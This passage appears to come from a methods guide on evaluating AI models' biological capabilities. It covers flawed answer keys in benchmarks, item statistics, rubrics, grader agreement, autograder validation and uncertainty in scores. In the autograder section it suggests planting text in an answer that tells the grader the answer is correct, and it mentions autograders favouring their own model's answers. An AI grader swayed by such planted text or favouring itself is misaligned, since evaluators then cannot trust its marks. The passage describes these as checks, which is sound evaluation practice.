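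Filtering out questions that models can answer makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If the models can solve 80% of the other 950, 190 of those remain after filtering. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The error rate therefore rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240) before review. Better models would raise it further, and if they could solve 95% of the 950 sound questions, more than half of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

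The reviewers therefore had a lot to catch, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Contributors also had a strong incentive to write questions the models would get wrong, because the project offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question it accepted.

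In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse put the contradicted share at 29%, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points.

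One of the disputed questions asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen eating. The keyed answer is nectar. FutureHouse found reports of related insects drinking nectar but none of snakeflies doing so. A missing report is weaker evidence against a key than a paper that contradicts it, and the contributor may have known of an obscure observation. In that case, the contributor should have cited it, and a reviewer with more time could have asked for the citation.

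The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, reported their own check in a September 2025 revision of the paper. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The organisers argued that this rate is normal for tests at this level, and noted that experts often disagree about complex health topics. The rate rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's. The rule for counting disagreement therefore explains part of the gap between the two audits. The rest may come from the different mix of questions, or from FutureHouse's use of published papers as its standard.

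The number of reviewers who must object before a question is removed affects both how many sound questions are lost and how many wrong keys are caught. Suppose three reviewers each object mistakenly to 10% of sound questions. At least one of them will object to 27% of the sound questions, but two or more will object to only about 3%. Requiring a majority therefore keeps more sound questions, but it also misses more wrong keys. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing a wrong key, a majority will catch about 65% of them, while a rule that acts on any objection will catch 94%. Evaluators can catch most wrong keys and keep most sound questions by letting one objection start a discussion without automatically removing the question.

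After the exam's release, its organisers invited the public to report faulty questions. FutureHouse also published a subset of the exam's chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks. FutureHouse's agent helped to select this subset, so it may favour that agent and others that search the literature in a similar way.

### Rejection rules in biosecurity benchmarks

Designers of biosecurity benchmarks also reject most of their draft questions, but partly for other reasons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) began with a threat model for bacteria, which ten biosecurity experts helped to divide into 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical biology training then wrote questions that someone attempting each task might ask. Every task went to at least three writers, including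 at least one expert. The team included novices because they ask different questions from experts.

This produced 2,991 draft questions. The researchers removed those that were incomprehensible or that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside questions about security in general. They kept 1,361, or 46%.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts for their benchmark by commissioning them online, running red-team exercises and searching existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, then assessed whether each remaining prompt could reveal that a model offers more than ordinary search tools do. These steps and some general quality checks left 1,010 prompts.

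The comparison with search tools is useful because a model adds little danger by repeating what a search engine already finds. However, the comparison could introduce the same kind of error as the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, because a search engine also fails on questions that have no sound answer. Reviewers therefore have to check separately that the remaining questions make sense.

The benchmark described in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) has no answer key. When the team tried it on a model, 15 experts rated the responses for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. This avoids errors in the key, but experts must judge what is correct during grading, once for every response. That takes far more expert time, though an error by one rater affects only one response instead of the results of every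 model tested.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions and an answer key. According to Cai, each question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, gives the necessary information, and asks which of several factors matter. The question writer has to be right about every factor, so an independent solver should judge each one separately.

The experts' low average on this test could mean that the questions are very specialised or that some keys are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra scored much higher, so most of the keys are probably right, unless the model had seen the answers or shares the writers' misconceptions. Reviewers could start checking for errors with the questions on which the model and the relevant specialists both gave an answer other than the key, especially if they gave the same one.

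### Difficulty and discrimination

Evaluators can also find suspect questions from the pattern of passes and failures. They need results for each question from many test-takers, who may be people or models. Item difficulty is the proportion who pass:

p = (number who pass the item) ÷ (number who attempt it)

The name is confusing, because a high value of p means an easy question. Item discrimination measures whether strong test-takers pass the question more often than weak ones. The simplest version ranks everyone by their score on the other questions, splits them into a top and a bottom group, and subtracts:

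D = p(top group) − p(bottom group)

Suppose 20 older models take the invented troubleshooting test. On a sound question, 9 of the top 10 models pass and 4 of the bottom 10 do, so p is 0.65 and D is 0.5. On another question, which asks why a gel shows no DNA bands, only 1 of the top 10 passes but 5 of the bottom 10 do, so p is 0.30 and D is −0.4. A negative D suggests that the key may be wrong. Perhaps the key gives a popular explanation that weaker models also give, while stronger models answer differently because a detail in the question rules it out.

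Splitting the models into two groups throws away information, so many evaluators use a correlation instead:

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score on the other questions for models that passed this one, M₀ is the same average for models that failed it, and s is the standard deviation of those scores across all models. If the 6 models that passed the gel question average 88 on the rest of the test, the 14 that failed average 108, and s is 20, then r is about −0.46, whereas sound questions normally have a positive r.

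Item response theory goes a step further and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ passes a question is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of passing, and a is its discrimination, which sets how quickly the chance rises with ability. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 2 should pass 88% of the time. When several models of that ability all fail, the question doesn't fit the theory, and a biologist should check the answer key. A negative estimate of a is the same warning as a negative D. Evaluators can also use the theory, but not D, to compare test-takers who answered different sets of questions, provided the sets overlap enough.

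If everyone fails a question, none of these methods can show whether the key is wrong or the question is just too hard. In both cases, p and D are 0, and r has no value because there are no passes to compare with the failures. The filter in Humanity's Last Exam selected questions of this kind, and the models that Phan and colleagues tested before release scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, so their results could do little to separate hard questions from faulty ones. Human specialists can tell them apart by solving the questions without the key.

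Another limitation is the small number of test-takers. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes question-by-question results from Humanity's Last Exam for 19 models and 1,792 questions. Only 39% of the possible results are included, an average of seven or eight models per question, so one model can change p by about 13 percentage points. Models from the same company may also share training data and mistakes, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated test-takers. Evaluators should therefore use these statistics to choose which questions to re-examine, and have experts decide whether those questions are flawed.

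The lab's table identifies each question from Humanity's Last Exam by a code and leaves out the text. A biosecurity team could publish the results of a sensitive test in the same form, without the answers, and outsiders could recalculate every statistic in this section without reading the questions.

### Rescoring after a correction

Suppose a re-examination of the invented test finds that 20 of its 200 questions were faulty, and that the grader marked every answer to them wrong, for both the model and the experts. After the team deletes them, the model still has 110 passes, out of 180, so its score rises from 55% to 61.1%. The experts still have 100 passes, so their score rises from 50% to 55.6%. The team took its threshold from the experts' score, so the threshold must also rise to 55.6%.

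This model's score is above the threshold both before and after the correction, so the conclusion stays the same. But if the team forgot to move the threshold, it would reach the wrong conclusion about a weaker model with 95 passes. That model's score rises from 47.5% to 52.8% after the deletion, which is above the old threshold of 50% but below the correct one. The team would announce that it could no longer rule the capability out, although the model passed five fewer questions than the experts both before and after the correction.

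Correcting a key is often better than deleting the question. If all 20 faulty questions concerned cell growth, deleting them would leave a gap in the test's coverage. The team can instead correct the keys and re-mark the original answers. If the model gains 12 passes and the experts gain 16, their scores become 61% (122 out of 200) and 58% (116 out of 200). Re-marking is possible only if the team kept the experts' written answers as well as their marks. A new key won't fix an unclear question, because the people and models who answered it may have understood it differently.

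A team can also bias the result by how it searches for errors. If it re-examines only the questions that the model failed, nearly every correction will raise the model's score. As with ambiguous questions, the reviewers should therefore not know how the tested model did. The team can use statistics from other models to choose questions for review. The reviewers should also get a random sample of the remaining questions, so that the team can estimate how many of those contain errors.

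### Questions that divide experts

Competent biologists can disagree about the answer to a question even after it has passed every check for mistakes. Sometimes the question is missing a detail. Gema and colleagues found law questions in MMLU that were based on American law but didn't specify it, and the answer to a troubleshooting question can similarly depend on an unspecified manufacturer's kit. Adding the detail usually resolves the disagreement. In other cases two answers are both good, and the key should accept either. Disagreements are difficult to resolve when the evidence is incomplete and experts weigh it differently.

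Test developers usually exclude questions on which experts disagree. Phan and colleagues banned open-ended questions and questions that depend on subjective interpretation because they wanted answers that a program could check. They acknowledge that a high score on such a test would not by itself show that a model can do research. Tests of laboratory work that exclude such questions have the same limitation. People tend to ask a senior colleague for help with problems that the manual doesn't settle, and senior colleagues are most likely to disagree about those problems, so a test that leaves them out covers the easier part of the job.

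A team can report such questions separately instead of deleting them. Suppose the invented test has no faulty questions, but experts disagree on 30 of the 200. Before the model is run, a panel lists every answer that at least two of its members would defend, and the grader accepts any of them. The model passes 100 of the 170 settled questions and 10 of the 30 disputed ones. A different group of experts, who did not help write the list, passes 80 and 20. The totals are still 110 and 100, but the model scores 59% to the experts' 47% on the settled questions and 33% to their 67% on the disputed ones. An institute that had deleted the 30 questions would have concluded that the model was better than its senior staff, and would have missed that it was worse on the disputed questions, where junior staff most need help.

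Whether excluding disputed questions does harm depends on how the team will use the score. A rule-out test can omit them, because failing even the settled questions is good evidence that a model lacks the capability. If a rule-in test omits them, the team could credit a model with expert judgement that the test never required.

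## Checking human graders and autograders

Even when a test has sound questions and a correct key, a grader has to decide whether each answer passes. A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but the invented troubleshooting test takes open-ended answers, and a model may describe the right cause in words that aren't in the key. The grader can be a person or a program, and a grader that is an AI model is called an autograder.

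### Writing and piloting a rubric

Graders mark open answers against a rubric, a set of written criteria. Suppose a question states that a routine DNA-copying reaction gave no product and that the freezer holding the enzyme broke down over the weekend. If the rubric requires only a good explanation of the failure, each grader has to decide what counts as good. A better rubric requires the answer to name the spoiled enzyme as the likely cause and to propose repeating the reaction with fresh enzyme. The rubric should also specify how to score an answer that meets only one of these criteria, or that names the enzyme only as one of fifteen possible causes.

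The team should pilot the rubric, because nobody can foresee every answer. They should collect perhaps thirty answers from people and older models, have two graders mark them separately, and read every answer on which the marks differ. They should also add some awkward answers, such as one that gives the right cause for a wrong reason, a sound cause missing from the rubric, and a refusal. After revising the wording, they should try it on fresh answers and freeze it before anyone marks the real test. If they have to change it later, they must re-mark every answer marked under the old version. Outsiders can check this process if the team keeps each dated version of the rubric, the pilot marks and the reasons for each change.

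Piloting can also show that a task cannot be graded. *SciWorkBench* (2026) describes a set of computer-based tasks drawn from real experiments. Its developers ran automated checks for mismatches between each task and its rubric, had independent experts review the tasks, and then tried them on AI agents to confirm that each could be completed and graded. Only 98 of 647 candidate tasks (15%) passed every stage.

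### The rubrics in LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench is a benchmark of life-science research tasks, and its developers have published both their rules for writing rubrics and several complete examples. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) describes 750 tasks by 173 scientists, each with a relevant doctorate and at least two years' experience in industry. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, an average of 25 per task.

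The guidelines ask writers to make each criterion specific and limited to one point, so that a grader can tell from the answer alone whether it is met. In the enzyme example, "names the spoiled enzyme and proposes a repeat" would break this rule, because graders wouldn't know how to mark an answer that did only one of the two. Each criterion also needs support from the task materials, accepted facts or expert consensus. Writers should avoid counting the same requirement twice, and should reward answers that help with the decision the scientist has to make.

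Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six automated review cycles. Among other things, reviewers checked that the rubric didn't reward anything the question hadn't asked for. Each task needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field. With fewer than ten experts, 90% agreement requires unanimity, so this rule probably excluded many disputed questions.

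A response passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points. The pass mark greatly affects how capable a model looks. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised life-science model, earned an average of 57.6% of the points but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time.

The published examples also show how difficult it is to follow the guidelines. In one task, a model analyses a tumour sample, recommends the one or two most promising targeted therapies, and gives statistics for their targets. But the rubric awards points for naming five possible targets and for giving statistics on each. The paper prints the statistical criteria for only one of the five. If the criteria for the other four are worth the same, the rubric totals exactly 100 points, and an answer that follows the instructions and covers only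 two targets can earn at most 73. One or two more mistakes would make that answer fail, while an answer that ignored the limit could earn full marks.

Another task is to judge whether a mouse study is enough to support an antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Only 5 of the rubric's 72 points are for concluding that it isn't. An answer that listed every weakness of the study and then drew the wrong conclusion would score 93%. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) justifies detailed rubrics on the grounds that an answer can reach the right conclusion and still be incomplete if it overlooks an important limitation. That is a good reason to award points for reasoning, but the team could also require the correct conclusion for a pass.

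LifeSciBench allows criteria that deduct points, although its printed examples contain none. Without deductions, a long answer that mixes good and bad advice can score as high as one that is entirely right. The original coding of the Active Site trial had a similar flaw.

### Choosing, training and blinding graders

Like question writers, graders need bench experience in the topic they mark. Writers can be poor graders of their own questions, because they may mark according to what they meant instead of what the rubric says. Suitable people are scarce. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, has only 80 tasks. It attributes the small size of such benchmarks to the time each task takes and the difficulty of recruiting professionals.

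Training can begin with practice answers that experienced graders have already agreed marks for. New graders mark them, discuss any differences, and then mark a fresh batch without help. The team decides beforehand how many they must get right to qualify. Standards can still drift during a long day of marking, so the team should mix in some of the practice answers and check whether graders give them the same marks. It also helps to mark all the answers to one question, in random order, before starting the next.

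Graders should not know which system wrote an answer, whether a person wrote it, what another grader decided or how close the total is to the threshold. An employee who knows that one more pass would delay a release has a reason to be strict. To hide the source of each answer, the team should mix the model's answers with those of the human experts. Graders may still recognize the model's answers by their style, because many models write long answers with headings and bullet points. The team can strip the formatting from all answers, but rewriting the text could change its meaning. The team can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the source of each answer. If half the answers are from humans and half from the model, and graders guess right 90% of the time, the blinding has failed and the team should disclose this in the report.

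Evaluators should record each grader's experience by topic, results in training, and guesses about the sources of answers. They should also keep a log of who marked which answer, when, and what the grader could see.

### Settling disagreements

Suppose two trained graders mark the 200 answers independently. They both pass 90 and both fail 70. They disagree on the other 40, with each grader passing 20 that the other fails. Each grader reports 110 passes, so the totals don't show that they disagreed at all. The final score could be anything from 90 to 130, and the model reaches the threshold of 100 only if at least 10 of the 40 disputed answers pass.

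Two graders can settle a disagreement by discussing the answer, with each pointing to the part of the rubric that supports their mark. This quickly catches slips, such as an overlooked sentence, but a junior grader may give in to a senior one. Alternatively, a third grader can mark the disputed answers without seeing the earlier marks, and the majority decides. The team should mix in some undisputed answers so that the third grader doesn't assume every answer is borderline. When graders award points instead of a pass or fail, the team can average their marks.

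The team should choose how to settle disputes before marking begins, and nobody who knows the running total should have the casting vote. The team must also keep the original marks, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how consistently the graders applied the rubric. If 25 of the 40 disputes involve the same criterion, its wording is probably at fault, and the team should fix it and re-mark the affected answers from both the model and the experts.

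### Kappa and other measures of agreement

The two graders agreed on 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they marked at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two graders who sort answers into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each grader passed 55% of the answers and failed 45%. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would both have passed 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the answers and both failed 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so pₑ is 50.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

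A higher percentage of agreement can go with a lower kappa. Imagine that the same graders mark a much stronger model and pass most of its answers:

| | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 170 |
| Both fail | 70 | 10 |
| Only the first grader passes | 20 | 10 |
| Only the second grader passes | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 82% |
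| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each grader now passes 90% of the answers, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better. The low kappa still reflects a real problem, because the graders have trouble agreeing on which answers are bad. Of the 30 answers from the stronger model that at least one grader failed, both failed only 10. The team should publish the four counts along with kappa, since a single figure can't show all this.

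Krippendorff's alpha fits better when there are more than two graders, when some graders have marked only some of the answers, or when the marks form an ordered scale such as poor, fair and good. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

On an ordered scale, alpha can weight a disagreement between "poor" and "good" more heavily than one between "fair" and "good". For the original model's pass-or-fail marks, alpha is also 0.60.

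For numerical scores, such as the percentages in LifeSciBench, an intraclass correlation is usually the better choice. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers, rather than from differences between graders or random error. The report should name the version used, because versions treat differences between graders differently. If one grader always gives ten points less than another, the absolute-agreement version counts that gap as disagreement, while the consistency version leaves it out. With a fixed pass mark of 70%, the gap can change which answers pass, so absolute agreement is the one to use. An ordinary correlation is also unaffected by the gap, and would be a perfect 1 for these two graders.

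Many researchers interpret kappa using labels that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, including "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. Krippendorff suggested requiring an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. His thresholds are also conventions, and neither set is based on studies of what happens when evaluators rely on a particular level of agreement. Chance variation makes the labels even less informative. With 200 answers, a kappa of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.71, which includes both moderate and substantial agreement.

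A more useful check is whether the disputes could change the conclusion. They could for the original model, because its score could fall above or below 100 depending on how they are resolved. The stronger model has a lower kappa, but it would score at least 170 even if every dispute went against it. An institute could therefore rely on the stronger model's result, but should not yet rely on the original model's.

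### RAND's studies of automated grading

Two experts can mark 200 answers in a few days. But if a team tests 20 models five times each on the same 200 questions, it has 20,000 answers, and few teams can pay experts to read them all. Teams can use autograders instead, and RAND, a US research organisation, was early to try one on biology. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an autograder to mark the instructions that 11 language models wrote for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary checks suggested that it matched human experts, but the researchers said that only a more rigorous study could establish whether it did. They also said that they still had to improve how their rubrics handled the order of steps.

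*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up, compared several ways of prompting an autograder. For biology knowledge, it reused 48 questions from the earlier project, with answers from one small model, Mistral-7B. Three biologists with doctorates had marked every answer. The team treated their average mark as correct and measured how far each autograder's marks were from it, as a proportion of the marking scale.

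Accuracy depended on both the model and the method. When GPT-4.1 got the whole rubric in one prompt, its average error was 12% of the scale, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 26%. When the models marked one item at a time, Claude's error fell to about 16%, but GPT-4.1's rose to 14%. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default, and suggest trying the item-by-item method with smaller models or long lists of criteria. LifeSciBench's grader marks each criterion separately. The RAND study can't show which method is better for today's graders, because 48 answers leave wide margins of error and all of the models it tested are now old, but a team can easily try both on its own test.

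The study also found that a more detailed rubric can make grading worse. In one method, a language model rewrote the rubric to add structure and examples. This hardly changed GPT-4.1's error on the biology questions, but raised it from 10% to 44% on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

For a non-expert comparison, RAND also had three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory college biology, grade the biology answers. GPT-4.1's error was about 5 percentage points lower than theirs in a simple comparison, but after adjusting for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4.1 therefore performed about as well as these non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost, which is a much weaker result than matching experts. All of the answers also came from one weak model, so the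 study didn't test whether the autograder would detect mistakes in a strong model's more polished answers.

### Validating an autograder

An autograder that worked in one study may not work in another, though developers often assume it will. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested this on two computer-science exams that human graders had also marked. The strongest commercial models graded about as accurately as people or better, but the best model on one exam was not necessarily the best on the other. The paper therefore advises checking a grader on the exam it will mark, which for a biology evaluation means the biology test itself.

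*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for such checks, with 45 questions on five cards (LLJ stands for "LLMs as judges"). The cards cover the context of the evaluation, the criteria, the trial phase, the final grading setup and the evaluation of the results. The framework draws on existing research in measurement and machine learning, and its worked examples come from text summarisation, safety training and data labelling. The questions apply well to biology grading, but nobody has yet shown that filling in the cards makes it more accurate.

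The team first settles on a fixed setup for the grader model. The cards should list the model's family, version, date of access and settings, the full prompt, and how the program converts the model's output into a score. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on modifying laboratory protocols, used the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning, to grade every response. It also compared two grader models and found no significant differences in scoring. This suggests that the choice between those two matters little, but both could still differ from experts in the same way.

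Next, the team draws a random sample of answers from several models and from the human experts. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend adding difficult cases, which may expose weaknesses early. The team should report results on these cases separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make the autograder look less accurate than it is in normal use. Specialists then mark the sample without seeing the autograder's marks and settle their disagreements in the usual way.

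Suppose experts judge 200 of the sample's 400 answers good and 200 bad. The autograder passes 180 of the good answers, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It fails 170 of the bad ones, so its specificity is 0.85. The team should publish both figures, because the overall accuracy, 87.5%, doesn't show whether the autograder is too strict or too lenient.

Even these two figures can hide a problem with a particular kind of answer. Suppose 80 of the bad answers ran to more than a page, and they account for 24 of the 30 bad answers that the autograder passed. Its specificity is then only 0.70 for long answers but 0.95 for short ones, and a wordy model will get a better score than it deserves. It is also useful to compare the figures across topics, between exact and open answers, and across models. With exact answers, the autograder may instead fail good ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind passed only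 14.8% of LifeSciBench's numerical tasks, and acknowledges that stricter grading may explain part of its weakness on tasks with exact answers. Comparing models can reveal self-preference, the tendency of some autograders to favour answers from their own model or a closely related one.

The team should also have the autograder mark the same answers several times. Because the answers are fixed, any difference in marks must come from the grader rather than from variation in the tested model's answers. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, graders that gave identical marks every time on one of the two computer-science exams didn't always do so on the other.

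Some weaknesses in an autograder appear only if the team tests for them. The team can add confident but irrelevant paragraphs to answers that experts failed and check whether any now pass. It can also tell the grader, in the text of an answer, that the answer is correct. A good autograder's marks should stay the same in both tests.

After any change to the model, prompt, rubric or type of question, the team has to validate the autograder again. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that GPT-4o agreed well with human graders when marking school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence (kappa between 0.73 and 0.75). When the researchers removed context from the prompts and stopped human oversight, kappa fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect. Baltes, Angermeir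 and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that commercial models can change while keeping the same version name, so a team may not know that its autograder has changed. A team can guard against this by keeping a few hundred expert-marked answers and having the autograder mark them again before each new evaluation.

LifeSciBench shows why the results of validation need publishing too. Its paper describes a check in which independent experts marked a sample of responses, and lists the statistics used to compare their marks with the automated ones, but it doesn't give the values or name the grader model. Readers therefore can't tell how accurate the grading was, or whether an OpenAI model marked the responses of the three OpenAI models in the comparison. The developers report that 453 other experts reviewed the tasks,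 with more than 96% agreement that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. But experts can agree that a task is realistic and still mark the same answer differently. STREAM, the reporting standard, has grading criteria that would help fill these gaps.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

If the team knows how often its autograder makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate what the score would have been without them. Let p be the true proportion of good answers. The autograder passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so the proportion it passes is:

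observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the corrected score:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the model's 55% came from an autograder with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected score is (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or 53.3%. This means about 107 answers were good, and the autograder passed 96 of them and 14 of the 93 bad ones, for a total of 110. The errors mostly cancelled out, and the model is still above the threshold.

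If the autograder also marked the human experts' answers, the team must correct the experts' score too, as it would after changing an answer key. With the same error rates, that score falls from 50% to 46.7%, and the threshold based on it falls by the same amount. If people marked the experts' answers accurately, the threshold stays at 50%.

The correction assumes that the error rates from the validation sample apply to the model under test. In the example above, specificity was only 0.70 for long answers. If this model writes only long answers and sensitivity is still 0.90, the same 110 passes give a corrected score of (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 41.7%, which is well below a threshold of 50%.

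Uncertainty about the error rates can matter just as much. With 200 bad answers in the sample, the true specificity could plausibly be between about 0.79 and 0.89. At 0.80, the corrected score is exactly 50%. The team should therefore report a range that includes this uncertainty, rather than 53.3% alone.

A poor autograder makes the correction useless. If sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.50, the formula's denominator is only 0.10, so every percentage point of error in the observed score becomes ten points in the corrected one. With the original error rates, the formula turns an observed score of 10% into an impossible −6.7%, which suggests that the error rates don't fit this model or that chance has distorted the figures. The formula applies only to pass-or-fail marks and can't identify which answers the autograder marked wrongly.

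A more direct approach is to have experts re-mark a random sample of the tested model's own answers. Suppose they check 50 and find that the autograder wrongly passed four and wrongly failed two. The net error is two answers in 50, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected score is 51%. This method doesn't rely on error rates from other models, and it works with numerical scores. But a sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of nearly 10 points. With a score this close to the threshold, the experts may as well mark all 200 answers.

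### When graders agree and are all wrong

All of these methods treat the experts' final marks as correct. If the rubric contains an outdated incubation temperature and every grader follows it, kappa will be 1 even though the marks are wrong. Graders can also share a mistaken belief that isn't in the rubric, just as a question's writer and solver can. In that case, the validation will count an autograder's correct mark as an error, and the correction will move the score further from the truth.

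Adding graders helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three graders each mark 10% of answers wrongly and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% of answers, but if all three make the same errors, the vote is still wrong on 10%. Autograders trained on similar data are likely to fall between these extremes. Baltes and colleagues describe a study in which three models voted on how to label app reviews and did only slightly better than the best single model. They also note that agreement among several human and AI judges can increase confidence but doesn't prove that any one of them is valid.

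A team can still use agreement between models to decide which answers its experts should check. In another study that Baltes and colleagues describe, models agreed more with people on tasks where the models agreed more with one another, and did badly on tasks where people also often disagreed. A team could therefore give experts all the answers on which two autograders differ. It should also give them a random sample of the rest, since otherwise nobody will find the mistakes that the autograders share.

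The best protection is a set of answers whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The institute could use its deliberately spoiled experiments here too. For example, it could write a question about the experiment with no enzyme and give the graders a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses. It would know which were right because it left the enzyme out itself. If experienced graders and the autograder all mark an answer that names the missing enzyme as wrong, the error is in the rubric or in an assumption they share.

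Evaluations of specialised biological models need a similar check. When a model designs new fluorescent proteins, a second model often grades them first by predicting how brightly each will glow. If both models were trained on the same natural proteins, they may both overrate a design that wouldn't glow at all. The team should make and measure a random selection of the designs, including some that the second model scored badly. If the team measures only the top-scoring designs, it won't find out how many good ones the second model rejected.

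## Repeating runs and stating uncertainty

Even with a perfect grader, a second run of the invented test would probably not give exactly 110 passes again. A language model usually picks each token of its answer partly at random, so an early difference in wording can lead it to a different diagnosis. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Inconsistent grading and changes to the setup add further variation, which we set aside for now.

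Agents tend to vary more, because an early choice affects every later step. In *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.2 repeated nine bioinformatics tasks four times each. Fa and colleagues compared the resulting lists, for example of genes, by dividing the number of entries that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Two tasks scored 1, while a comparison of genomes scored 0.004. The paper gives the average as 0.43, but the nine published values average 0.48. The lower figure seems to include a tenth task, which the agent ran only once, as a zero. Fa and colleagues attribute the variation partly to the agent's choice of tool settings and statistical methods. Competent analysts also differ on such choices, so not all of this variation is error.

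### Variation between runs and between questions

Suppose that over many runs of the invented test, the model would always pass 70 questions, always fail 50, and pass each of the other 80 half the time. It would average 110 passes per run, and variation between runs would put about 95% of scores between 101 and 119. The score also depends on which 200 questions the team wrote, because a different set could have had more or fewer that the model always passes. Repeating the same questions can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

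Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody has seen. If a model answers n independent questions K times each, the standard error of its average score is:

standard error = √((between-item variance + within-item variance ÷ K) ÷ n)

Between-item variance measures how much the model's pass rate differs from question to question, and within-item variance measures how much its results vary on the same question. A question with pass rate p has a within-item variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each of the 80 uncertain questions and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.10. The between-item variance is 0.1475. The two add up to 0.2475, or 0.55 × 0.45, so a team with only one run can calculate the standard error without knowing how the variance divides between them.

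If the average stays at 55%, more runs have this effect:

| Runs of the same 200 questions | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 48.1–61.9% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 48.8–61.2% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 49.3–60.7% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 49.5–60.5% |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 49.7–60.3% |

The 50% threshold stays inside the interval no matter how many times the team repeats the test. New questions would narrow the interval more. Five runs of 200 questions produce 1,000 answers with a standard error of 2.9 points, while one run of 1,000 independent questions would have a standard error of 1.6 points. But runs usually cost much less than validated questions, so a few repeats are often still worthwhile.

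The team should average the five results for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers from the five runs as independent results. That gives an interval of 51.9% to 58.1%, and the team would wrongly conclude that the model was clearly above the threshold.

The team should also keep to the number of runs in its pre-registered plan and report all of them. Suppose a weaker model averages 102 passes, with the same variation between runs. About 29% of its runs would fall below 100, so a team that made five runs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one that appeared to rule out the capability.

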